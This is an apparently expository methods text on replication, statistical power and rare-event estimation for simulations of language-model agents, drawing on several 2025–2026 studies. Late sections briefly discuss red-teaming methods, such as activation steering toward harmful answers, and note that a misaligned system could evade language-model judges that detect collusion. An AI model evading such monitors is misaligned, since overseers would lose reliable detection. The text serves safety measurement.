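*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) examines how interaction affects agents that start out almost identical. In each run, eight copies of the model Qwen3-122B-FP8, with the same instructions and settings, form a committee that divides a budget among five areas. The budget is a $10 million community grant in the Greenfield scenario and $5 million to help a company adapt to AI in the Riverton scenario. The copies differ only in their private briefs. Four receive brief A and four receive brief B, which describes the same problem with different priorities.

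In the main condition, the agents in each set of four talk only to one another. The discussion lasts 30 rounds, each with four conversations between random pairs. Before and after it, every agent answers the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire that is unrelated to budgets and gives five trait scores between 1 and 5. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores. The result of a run is the average drift of its eight agents.

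The other conditions remove the briefs, the conversations or both, or replace conversation with solitary writing.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and solitary writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation only | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

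A further condition served only as a reference. In its seven runs per scenario, all eight agents received brief A and could talk freely.

The main comparison keeps the briefs and switches conversation on or off. Conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait. The researchers tested this with the card-dealing method, using one card for each run's average. There are 1,287 ways to deal 13 cards into piles of eight and five. In Greenfield, no other deal produced a gap as large as the real one, so p = 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. In Riverton, p was 0.0039.

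The solitary-writing control suggests that talking to others accounts for only a small part of this shift. Agents in this control made as many model calls as those in the main condition, 720 for content and 240 for memory, but had no partners. In each round they reasoned privately about the budget, reconsidered, and wrote down their preferred division. Their drift was 0.688 and 0.713 above the level with briefs only, about three-quarters of the full shift. The remaining differences between conversation and solitude, 0.23 and 0.20, were not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39).

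The shift also varied by model. In follow-up tests with eight and five runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini showed clear increases in both scenarios, while GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed. An earlier comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is harder to interpret because the two conditions used different model names at the provider.

A change in the average does not show that agents depend on one another. A drug can lower the blood pressure of a thousand patients who never meet, and those patients are still independent observations. The intraclass correlation measures dependence more directly, and Zheng and colleagues estimated it in four cases. It was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton when agents had briefs and conversation, and 0.129 and 0.043 when they had only briefs. The highest value gives the largest design effect they report, 1.91, but it comes from agents that never spoke. These estimates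 therefore provide no evidence that conversation made agents in the same run more alike in how far they drifted.

The estimates do not show that the agents were independent either, because with only five or eight runs they are very uncertain. The usual 95% interval for the highest one, which assumes bell-shaped data, is about −0.04 to 0.7, so the true design effect could be anywhere from 1 to almost 6. A negative value means that agents in the same run differed more than agents from different runs. This can happen by chance, or because the two halves of the committee received different briefs, never talked to each other and drifted by different amounts. The drift score also ignores direction, so two agents that move closer together can get the same score as two that move apart.

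The agents' stated beliefs on the topic they discussed show signs of dependence. The researchers compared the wording of these beliefs within and between the two halves. In Greenfield, the wording overlapped more within a half than between halves, and this difference grew from 0.059 in round 5 to 0.087 in round 30. Among the solitary writers, it stayed almost flat. A low correlation for one outcome therefore doesn't guarantee a low correlation for another.

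Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate. The design of such experiments supports this better than their four correlations do, because the experimenter applies a condition to a whole run and the agents in it can affect one another. Comparing run averages is valid whatever ρ is, and it loses little precision if the agents turn out to be independent. A 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean for ten runs and 1.98 for 100 independent agents, so using runs makes it only about 14% wider.

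### When to use data on individual agents

Agents can count as separate observations if they never affect one another, as in the independent world of Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, which supplied 1,440 observations. Researchers have to look for indirect links as well as conversations. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026), agents share no memory and each makes a single decision, but their purchases form a waiting line that connects earlier decisions to later ones. In the town, a market price or a shared food store would also link agents indirectly.

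Data on individual agents are also suited to questions about a single run. If a town collapses in run 7, an investigator may want to know who stopped sharing food and whether the agents nearest the store lasted longest. The log records every agent, so the investigator can describe what happened without estimating anything about other runs. The analysis becomes pseudoreplication only when someone uses the number of agents as the sample size for a claim about how model A's towns generally behave.

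For general claims, the simplest method is to reduce each run to one number, as Hurlbert and Krishnamachari recommend. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) does this for an online forum. It ran the same specification 30 times with different seeds, computed each measure separately for every run, and based its confidence intervals on the spread across the 30 results. Krishnamachari also describes a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole runs at random.

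A multilevel model, also called a mixed-effects model, keeps the individual rows but records which run each came from. In its simplest form, the outcome of one agent is

outcome = overall mean + effect of the condition + run offset + individual remainder

The run offset is the good or bad luck that all agents in a run share. If these offsets have variance τ² and the remainders have variance s², the average for a condition with k runs of m agents has variance

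τ²/k + s²/(km)

Adding agents reduces only the second term, while adding runs reduces both. Agents therefore don't count as extra runs even when this model is used. For simply comparing two conditions, Hurlbert considers such methods no more powerful than run averages and easier to get wrong. These methods are more useful for questions about differences within runs, such as whether an agent's job or its previous conversation predicts what it does next.

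The offsets have to match the structure of the data. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which tests how repetition changes agents' ratings of 100 statements, includes an offset for each statement and another for each simulation run within it. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) has 2,560 runs with 48 agents each. It analyses consensus with one row per run, which is appropriate because consensus is a property of the whole group. For individual outcomes it uses 122,880 agent rows, with offsets for the statement and the network but none for the run itself. If the 48 agents in a run share random variation that those two offsets don't capture, the results could look more precise than they are.

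Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, used a multilevel model to analyze a simulated town of 25 agents, split at random into two groups. They repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. These statements described whether the other group threatened the agents' safety and resources (a realistic threat) or their values and traditions (a symbolic threat). Each threat could be present or absent, which gave four conditions. The researchers ran each condition ten times for three simulated days, with a new seed and new group assignments each time.

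The 40 runs produced 527,387 actions, which the researchers condensed into 37,105 rows, each covering one agent for one hour. Realistic threat increased hostile actions more than symbolic threat, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, and symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was already present. Agents also committed fewer hostile acts in the hour after more friendly or neutral contact between the groups, a pattern that can't be seen in run averages. The experimenters did not control this contact, so this result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the results for threat.

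The methods section lists offsets for both agents and runs, but the description of the main result mentions only agents. This matters because the same 25 characters appear in every run, so an offset for a character captures its habits across all 40 runs but not the chance variation that all 25 characters share within one run. As a check, Abdurahman and colleagues added up the agents' actions and analysed the town as a whole, which gave nearly the same coefficients, 0.33 and 0.17. But this still leaves 2,050 hourly rows from 40 runs, or about 51 related rows per run. A stricter check would calculate one rate of hostile actions for each run and compare the 40 rates, ten from each condition.

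## How many runs a comparison needs

Whether ten runs per condition are enough depends on how much runs vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Before the main experiment, a team can choose the main outcome and the smallest difference in it that would matter, then run a small pilot to estimate run-to-run variance. It can then calculate how many runs it needs and write down how it will analyse them.

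The smallest difference that matters is a judgement based on the purpose of the study and can't be calculated from the data. Someone choosing between models A and B for the ten-agent town might not care about an average difference of one surviving agent, but might care about a difference of three.

A study planned around the difference seen in a pilot can have too few runs, because the pilot may overstate the true difference. Suppose model A's town collapsed in two of ten pilot runs and model B's in six of ten. A study planned around rates of 20% and 60% would have 23 runs per model. If the true rates are 20% and 50%, that study has only about 57% power. The risk is greater because teams are most likely to go ahead after pilots with unusually large differences.

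### Deriving the number of runs

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal in both conditions, and let n be the number of runs per condition. Each condition's mean has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n and a standard error of σ√(2/n).

At the two-sided 5% level, a difference is significant if it lies more than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences from repeated studies form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of them lie above a point z₂ = 0.84 standard errors below δ. Power is therefore 80% when that point falls exactly on the significance threshold, which means that δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

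n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

With these values, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7, so detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per condition, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. The formula treats σ as known, but a t-test, the usual test for comparing two means, estimates σ from the same runs. This adds about one run per condition, bringing the totals to 17 and 64.

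For model A's town, σ is about 3.5 agents. Detecting a difference of three agents takes about 22 runs per model, and detecting a difference of one agent takes about 190.

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula for their software benchmark. For a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, they calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Detecting the two-point improvement with 95% power takes 15.

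Their table also lists some large improvements as detectable with one run per agent, but only because it treats σ as known. A single run gives no information about spread. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) compares the simple formula with the t-test calculation for a paired design, in which each unit has a score before and after a change. To detect a gain of 10 points, the simple formula gives 12 units and the t-test calculation gives 14. For a gain of 5 points, they give 45 and 47. The correction adds only two units in each case, and it matters most in small studies.

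### Comparing collapse rates

For an outcome scored 0 or 1, such as whether the town collapses, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of collapse. This is 0.16 for a rate of 20% and 0.25 for a rate of 50%. Replacing 2σ² with the sum of these two variances gives 7.85 × 0.41 / 0.3², so detecting the difference between these rates takes about 36 runs per condition.

The usual calculation is slightly stricter. A significance test starts from the assumption that the two rates are equal, so the threshold should use their average, p̄ = 35%:

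n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 39 runs per condition. Fisher's exact test needs about 45, because collapses are counted in whole numbers, which usually keeps the test's false-alarm rate below 5%.

Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Distinguishing 20% from 40% takes 82 runs per condition, and distinguishing 20% from 30% takes 294. At the prices Gong and colleagues measured for ten agents over seven days, the 78 total runs needed to distinguish 20% from 50% would cost about $8,000 with Concordia and a little over $500 with E2Sim.

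When a planned analysis is too complicated for a power formula, researchers can estimate its power by generating many artificial datasets with a known difference and counting how often the analysis detects it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) does this for a study with 50 runs per condition. The power to detect a 15-point change in how well agents followed instructions was at least 98% for every factor. For a 10-point change, it was 99% for two of the factors but only 70% for file size, where the test compares several sizes at once. A number of runs that is ample for one question can therefore be too small for another in the same study.

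The written plan should also cover runs that fail. *Instruction Adherence* sets aside 43 records in which the agent produced no code and reports how often this happened as a separate outcome. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for 38 of the 43. Dropping such cases without reporting them can make the model that fails most often look better than it is. In the town, a server crash is a reason to repeat a run, but a run that stops because the agents have stopped responding may itself be a collapse.

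### How far to trust a pilot

The number of runs needed depends on σ², so an error in the estimated standard deviation has a large effect. For bell-shaped outcomes, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation can be calculated from the pilot's size alone. The last column below converts this interval into runs per condition for a pilot whose estimate gives 17.

| Pilot runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per condition actually needed |
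|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6 to 620 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 7 to 131 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 9 to 54 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 11 to 30 |

A pilot of three runs is almost useless for planning, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that solve planning and scheduling problems, repeats one configuration three times. It reports the standard deviations only descriptively, without confidence intervals, which is sensible for so few runs.

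With a pilot of ten runs, a cautious team can plan for a standard deviation 30% above the pilot's estimate. The raised figure will be at least as large as the true standard deviation in about 80% of pilots, and using it increases a plan of 17 runs per condition to about 28.

These figures assume that results follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their benchmark scores for this, and 11 of their 12 groups of ten runs passed. They note that the test, a standard one, can miss departures from a bell curve in samples this small. The assumption is plausible for their scores because each one adds up results from 500 separate tasks. A society's final state is not a sum of independent parts, so its distribution can look very different from a bell curve.

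### When runs end in one of two states

Suppose half of one model's towns end with ten active agents and half with none, while every town with another model ends with five. Both means are five, so a comparison of means would find no difference, even though the first model never produces a town with five active agents. Outcomes in Qi and Guan's traffic simulation with five language-model cars were split in the same way.

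In *Simulation Experiments and Significance Tests*, Troitzsch argues that the distribution of a simulation's results matters much more than a test of means, because it is usually not bell-shaped.

Two-state outcomes can also make a pilot underestimate the variance. Model A's ten runs had a variance of 12, but the eight surviving towns alone had a variance of only 2.6. If a pilot included only survivors, the formula would give about 5 runs per condition to detect a difference of three agents, when the true requirement is about 22. With a collapse rate of 20%, about half of all three-run pilots would contain no collapse, as would a third of five-run pilots and a tenth of ten-run pilots.

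For such outcomes, the main result should be the share of runs that end in each state, with a confidence interval. For model A, that is the collapse rate of 20%, with an interval from 3% to 56%. The researchers can then separately describe the surviving towns, which had between 5 and 10 active agents, and plot every run as a point so readers can see both groups.

Comparing only the surviving towns of two models can mislead. If model B's weaker towns all collapse, the rest may look healthier than model A's, even though model B is worse overall.

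However, researchers should not force every outcome into two categories. If the results form a single bell curve, splitting them at the middle into "high" and "low" discards information, so detecting a small difference takes about 57% more runs. Researchers should also define collapse before the main runs, because a team that moves the boundary afterwards can often find one that favours its hypothesis.

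### The limits of three, four or five runs

A permutation test does not assume that results follow a bell curve, but the number of runs limits how small its p-value can be. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the six results to the two conditions, three to each. Even if every run in one condition beats every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, because the reverse assignment is equally extreme.

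| Runs per condition | Possible deals | Smallest two-sided p | Smallest p after correction for 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 0.032 |

A comparison of three collapses in three runs with none in three cannot be significant at the 5% level. A t-test on three runs per condition can produce a much smaller p-value, but it does so by assuming that results follow a bell curve, which three runs are far too few to check.

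The last column matters because most studies test more than one thing. If a team runs 15 independent tests and none of the effects exists, it has a 54% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1.

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) shows how the two limits combine. The study simulates a language model that sends persuasive messages to a network of 80 agents to make them cooperate. Only the sender is a language model, and the agents follow equations. Every ten steps, the program has six candidate messaging policies, many of them deliberately manipulative, and selects one in one of three ways:

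- In the unconstrained mode, it selects the policy expected to increase cooperation most.
- In the naive mode, it rejects policies that use fear, misleading claims or excessive intensity, then selects the most intense one left.
- In the governed mode, it applies the same filter, then weighs cooperation against the risk of manipulation and also weakens the effect of the chosen message.

De Curtò and de Zarzà ran each mode with five seeds. Their main outcome was the product of four scores, for cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness. It averaged 0.737 in the governed mode, 0.726 in the naive mode and 0.650 in the unconstrained mode.

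All five governed runs scored higher than all five unconstrained ones on this outcome, and also on autonomy, integrity and fairness. Each of these comparisons therefore had the smallest p-value that five runs against five allow, 0.0079. But the researchers compared three pairs of modes on five measures, and correcting for those 15 tests multiplies the p-value by 15, to 0.12. No result could have been significant after the correction. One more run per mode would have made significance possible, because perfect separation with six runs against six gives a corrected p-value of 0.032.

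Alternatively, they could have named one comparison on one outcome as the main test in advance, and the p-value of 0.0079 would then have needed no correction. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary here, because the main outcome is calculated from the other four, so the tests are far from independent.

The effect sizes are more informative than the corrected p-values. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation between runs. Between governed and unconstrained runs, d was 4.9 on the main outcome and 10.7 on autonomy, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. With five runs per mode, these estimates are imprecise. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% interval around 4.9 extends from about 2 to 7.5. But even with a d of 2, a randomly chosen governed run would score higher than a randomly chosen unconstrained one about 92% of the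 time, so there is little doubt that the governed mode scores higher in this program.

These values are weaker evidence about real societies. The program calculates autonomy by subtracting a multiple of the agents' average exposure to messages, adjusted for how susceptible they are, and the governed mode reduces exposure by design. The autonomy gap therefore follows almost directly from the equations. A very large d can come from a strong effect, a program with little randomness, or both.

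The difference between the governed and naive modes is much less certain. On the main outcome, d was 1.0 and the uncorrected p-value was 0.22. De Curtò and de Zarzà nevertheless cite the naive mode's slightly lower score as confirmation that filtering alone is insufficient. Detecting an effect of this size with 80% power takes about 17 runs per mode, more than three times as many as they had.

### Thirty runs against thirty real months

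*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* models a technology forum on Voat, a defunct website similar to Reddit, and compares 30 simulated months with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. The simulation starts with 50 agents, which have no memory of their own, and agents join and leave every day. The researchers set the simulated forum's size and activity levels using ten other periods of real data, then computed the same measures for every simulated and real month.

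| Outcome over 30 days | Simulation, mean (standard deviation) | Real forum, mean (standard deviation) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads started | 593 (32) | 569 (146) | 0.23 |
| Unique users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) | 0.16 |
| Daily active users | 37.3 (1.4) | 32.7 (9.8) | 0.66 |
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) | 0.90 |
| Average thread length | 2.53 (0.08) | 2.25 (0.22) | 1.68 |
| Average toxicity | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.020) | 1.33 |

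The 99% confidence intervals for the simulation and the real forum overlap on the first three outcomes but not on the last three. Thirty runs are therefore enough to establish that the simulated forum has more comments, longer threads and more toxic language than the real one.

Comparing 30 runs with 30 periods is not enough to establish that the first three outcomes match. According to the study's power analysis, this comparison has 80% power at the 1% level only for differences of about d = 0.91 or more. For the number of threads, that is a difference of about 96 a month, or 17% of the real average. The researchers therefore describe the overlaps as coarse agreement.

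Checking whether two intervals overlap is also a poor test of a difference. The intervals for daily active users overlap slightly, but the 95% interval for the difference in means is about 0.9 to 8.3 users. This excludes zero, so the simulated forum is probably busier each day.

To support a claim that a simulation matches reality, a team should decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, then check whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. For threads started, the 95% interval extends from about 5% below the real average to 14% above it. This supports a claim that the simulation is within 20% of the real average, but not within 10%.

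Repeated runs also show how much a simulation's results vary, which a comparison of averages misses. The number of threads varied more than four times as much between real months as between simulated ones, and the number of comments more than five times as much. This may be partly because the real months come from different stages in the forum's life, while every simulated month starts from the same settings. Still, a researcher who used this simulation to predict how much a forum's activity fluctuates would get a figure far too low.

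An overall average can also hide opposite errors. Opening posts in the simulation were almost four times as toxic as real ones (average scores of 0.116 simulated and 0.031 real), while comments were less toxic than real ones (0.161 and 0.189). Averaging over all posts and comments makes the mismatch look much milder than it is.

### Can a team buy significance with more runs?

Some modellers reject significance tests for simulations altogether. White, Rassweiler and colleagues give two reasons in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. A modeller can make almost any difference significant by adding enough runs. The test also starts by assuming that the conditions do not differ, which the modeller knows is false because they programmed them differently.

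The main example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Its creators ran about 24,000 simulations to compare three formulas for how lobsters hunt. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, yet the creators looked at the results and concluded that the choice of formula made little difference. With 8,000 runs per formula, a comparison of two means has 80% power to detect a difference of just 4% of a standard deviation.

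Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough*, repeat the objection and propose a different rule for when to stop. The modeller starts with at least 30 runs, calculates the variance of each outcome divided by its mean, and recalculates this ratio after each further run. The modeller stops once the ratio has changed by less than a fixed amount for a set number of runs in a row.

This rule gives a stable estimate of how much runs vary, but it does not account for the size of the difference the researchers need to detect. Two conditions can both have stable variances while the difference between their means remains uncertain. The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement, so the same threshold can require a different number of runs if a team records survival in hours instead of days.

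The argument that runs are nearly free doesn't apply well to societies of language-model agents. Lofgren and colleagues say it is "very rare" for a simulation to be too expensive to repeat enough times, but this is common with language models. White and colleagues themselves accept that significance is a more useful guide in field ecology, where repeats are expensive and a significant effect is therefore likely to be large enough to matter. A study with ten expensive runs per condition is more like a field experiment than the reef model.

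The second reason is partly right. Two different language models almost certainly have different collapse rates. But the researcher usually does not know which rate is higher and cannot work it out from the code, so a test helps judge whether the data are sufficient to tell. The objection is stronger for de Curtò and de Zarzà's autonomy score, where the equations largely determine the direction of the difference in advance.

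White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the difference and comparing it with a threshold chosen before the runs. This advice works however much compute a simulation needs, as long as the report includes a confidence interval, because an effect size estimated from a few runs can be badly wrong.

Suppose a team decides in advance that the smallest difference in collapse rates that would matter is ten percentage points. It runs each model 39 times, and model A's town collapses in 8 runs and model B's in 19. The difference is 28 points and the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the result is significant. But the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 to 46 points. The team can conclude that model B's town collapses more often, and that the difference is probably large, but it has not ruled out a difference too small to matter.

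The team needs more runs to rule out a difference smaller than ten points. If the true rates are 20% and 50%, it needs about 80 runs per model to have an 80% chance that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above ten points. With thousands of runs, a difference of one point could become statistically significant, but its interval would lie entirely below the ten-point threshold, and the team would report that the difference is too small to matter.

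## How many runs it takes to rule out a rare outcome

Comparing two collapse rates requires towns that collapse in at least some runs, but safety questions often concern an outcome that no run has produced yet. One collapse would show that a town can collapse, while a team with 20 runs and no collapses can only calculate an upper bound on the collapse rate.

### What clean runs rule out

Suppose that runs are independent and each has the same probability p of collapse. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

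(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the collapse rate were above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), n runs in a row without a collapse would happen less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n when n is large. The upper bound on the collapse rate is therefore roughly 3/n, an approximation that works well for about 30 runs or more.

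| Clean runs | Highest collapse rate left open | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues ran each value condition three times. Three runs without a collapse are too few to rule out a collapse rate above 50%.

A team that plans 299 runs to support a 1% limit on the collapse rate should also consider how likely a town well below that limit is to pass. A town with a true collapse rate of 0.1% still has a 26% chance of at least one collapse in 299 runs, which would fail the test. Making 473 runs and allowing one collapse supports the same limit, and the same town would pass about 92% of the time. The team has to choose the plan before it starts, because adding runs after a collapse until the result looks acceptable makes the 95% confidence level wrong.

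### Ten thousand deployments

A collapse rate of one in a thousand runs can matter a great deal when many copies of a system run. Suppose a company plans to run a ten-agent town for each of 10,000 customers, for fifteen days each. It should expect ten collapses, and the chance of having none is 0.999^10,000, or less than one in 20,000. Yet a test with 20 runs would show no collapses 98% of the time.

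If 299 runs produce no collapse, the collapse rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which would affect 100 of every 10,000 customers. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a collapse. At the prices Gong and colleagues measured for ten agents over seven days, those runs would cost about $21,000 with E2Sim and $308,000 with Concordia.

This bound still allows ten collapses among the 10,000 towns. For a 95% chance that none collapses, the rate has to be below about five in a million. Supporting that limit would take about 584,000 runs without a collapse, which would cost more than $4 million even with the cheaper software.

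### When the bound is too low

The formula treats every run as independent evidence. Suppose a team makes 300 runs in 30 batches of ten, and the runs in each batch reuse the same stored model replies. In the worst case, all ten runs in a batch have the same outcome, so the team has only 30 independent observations and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Salako and Muhammad warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect on such assessments.

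The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, and small changes in those conditions can change the rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give harmful answers to 309 harmful questions and to 25 rewordings of each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in eight million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 28% for the rewording with the highest estimate.

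Each run must also last as long as the period being studied. If the daily risk is constant, an upper limit of 1% on the risk over fifteen days becomes 9.6% over 150 days. If debts or grudges build up over time, the risk could be much higher, and fifteen-day runs would not reveal it.

Finally, the researchers have to notice the event when it happens. If a detector catches a fraction s of all collapses and gives no false alarms, a run without an alarm has probability 1 − sp. The bound on p becomes

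(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

A detector that misses half of all collapses doubles the upper limit on the collapse rate. If it raises no alarms in 299 runs, the rate could still be as high as 2%, and if it raises none in 20 runs, as high as 28%. Three runs without an alarm can't rule out any collapse rate, even 100%, because this detector would miss three collapses in a row 12.5% of the time. Bringing the limit back down to 1% takes 598 runs without an alarm.

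The detector's sensitivity, s, is also an estimate. If researchers test it on 20 known cases and it finds 10, the 95% confidence interval for s is 27% to 73%. If s is 27%, the upper bound on the outcome's rate after 299 runs with no detections is 3.7%.

A program can detect a collapse by counting active agents, but detecting an event such as secret collusion takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Angell and colleagues note that such judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade them. If the detector always misses one kind of event, more runs will not reveal it.

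### Making the event more common

Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare event with far fewer runs. Researchers run an altered version of the system in which the event is more common, then weight each run by its probability in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one. The estimated rate is the total weight of the runs with the event, divided by the number of all runs.

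Suppose a town collapses if and only if three particular agents all hoard food on the first day, and each independently does so with probability 10%. The collapse rate is then 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the researchers alter the model so that each agent hoards with probability 50%, the town collapses in 12.5% of runs, and each collapse has a weight of (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008. Ten collapses in 80 altered runs would give an estimated collapse rate of 10 × 0.008 / 80 = 0.001 for the original model.

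The standard error of this estimate is about 30% of the true rate. With ordinary runs, the squared relative error is (1 − p)/(pn), where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs, so the same precision would take about 11,100 runs.

Angell and colleagues applied the method to single answers from language models. They created unsafe versions of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a team using a hosted model usually lacks.

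Long runs are harder. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. Runs in Zhang and colleagues' community averaged 3,660 model calls. If the ratio for each call were randomly 10% above or below 1, the weights of typical runs would differ by factors of several hundred, and a few runs would dominate the estimate.

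The altered system can also miss one of the causes of the event. Suppose a town can collapse either from theft or because its agents stop working, and the altered system makes only theft more common. Most studies using it would then underestimate how often towns collapse, and all the collapses they did observe would appear to be caused by theft.

Yang and colleagues tried to limit both problems by training the altered model to produce the event while penalising large departures from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But for such events on the smaller model, errors in 95% of repeated estimates ranged up to a factor of about 16.

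A team with a hosted model can still use importance sampling for chance events that its own program controls. If a harvest fails in 1% of runs, the program can raise the failure rate to 50% and give each run with a failed harvest a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The language model is unchanged, so its probabilities cancel out of the weight. This helps only if failed harvests cause most of the collapses.

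### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the system unchanged and divides the path to a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, uses it to estimate how often a simulated wireless network fails to recover from a long delay. For a town that collapses about once in a thousand runs, it could work like this:

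1. Start 300 runs. Stop each run when four agents are inactive and save its complete state, or let it continue to the end of day 15. Suppose 30 runs, or 10%, reach four inactive agents.
2. Draw 300 starting points at random from the 30 saved states, so that each is used about ten times. Continue from them with new random numbers until seven agents are inactive or day 15 ends. Suppose 30 runs reach seven.
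3. Draw 300 starting points from these 30 new states and continue until all ten agents are inactive or day 15 ends. Suppose 30 towns collapse.

The estimated collapse rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. López approximates the squared relative error by adding (1 − p)/(pM) for each stage, where p is now the probability of completing that stage and M is the number of runs in it. The sum here is 3 × 0.9/(0.1 × 300) = 0.09, so the relative standard error is again about 30%. The procedure takes 900 runs, many of them partial, instead of 11,100 full ones.

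The formula doesn't account for the shared history of runs continued from the same saved state. If most of the final collapses descend from two or three early runs, the true error is larger than the formula gives. Researchers can measure the true error by repeating the procedure from the beginning several times.

The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state and continue with fresh randomness. For a town, that state includes every agent's memory, the environment and any messages still waiting for delivery. Each stage must also be small enough that some runs are likely to complete it. If only 1% of runs complete a stage and the team makes 100, there is a 37% chance that none will complete it and the estimate will be zero.

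Splitting also depends on a score that measures how close a run is to the event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sorted partly written responses into groups, gave each group about the same number of continuations, and adjusted the weights to compensate. The average over many repetitions is correct whatever the score, but a poor score can make individual estimates inaccurate.

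In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. When the method used a random score, about 91% of its estimates were zero, and it was less than a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling. Scoring the unfinished text for toxicity also did worse than ordinary sampling, because early text is a poor predictor of how a story will end. When Liu and colleagues grouped early text by the model's internal activations and scored toxicity only later, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

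In the town, the number of inactive agents would be a poor score if a mistaken instruction could stop all ten at once. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with rare timing, such as an alarm that fails after the inspection that would have found the fault but before the emergency. Many outcomes have no obvious score, such as Yang and colleagues' example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. The ideal score would be the probability that the event will eventually happen, but calculating that probability is the problem the score is meant to help solve.

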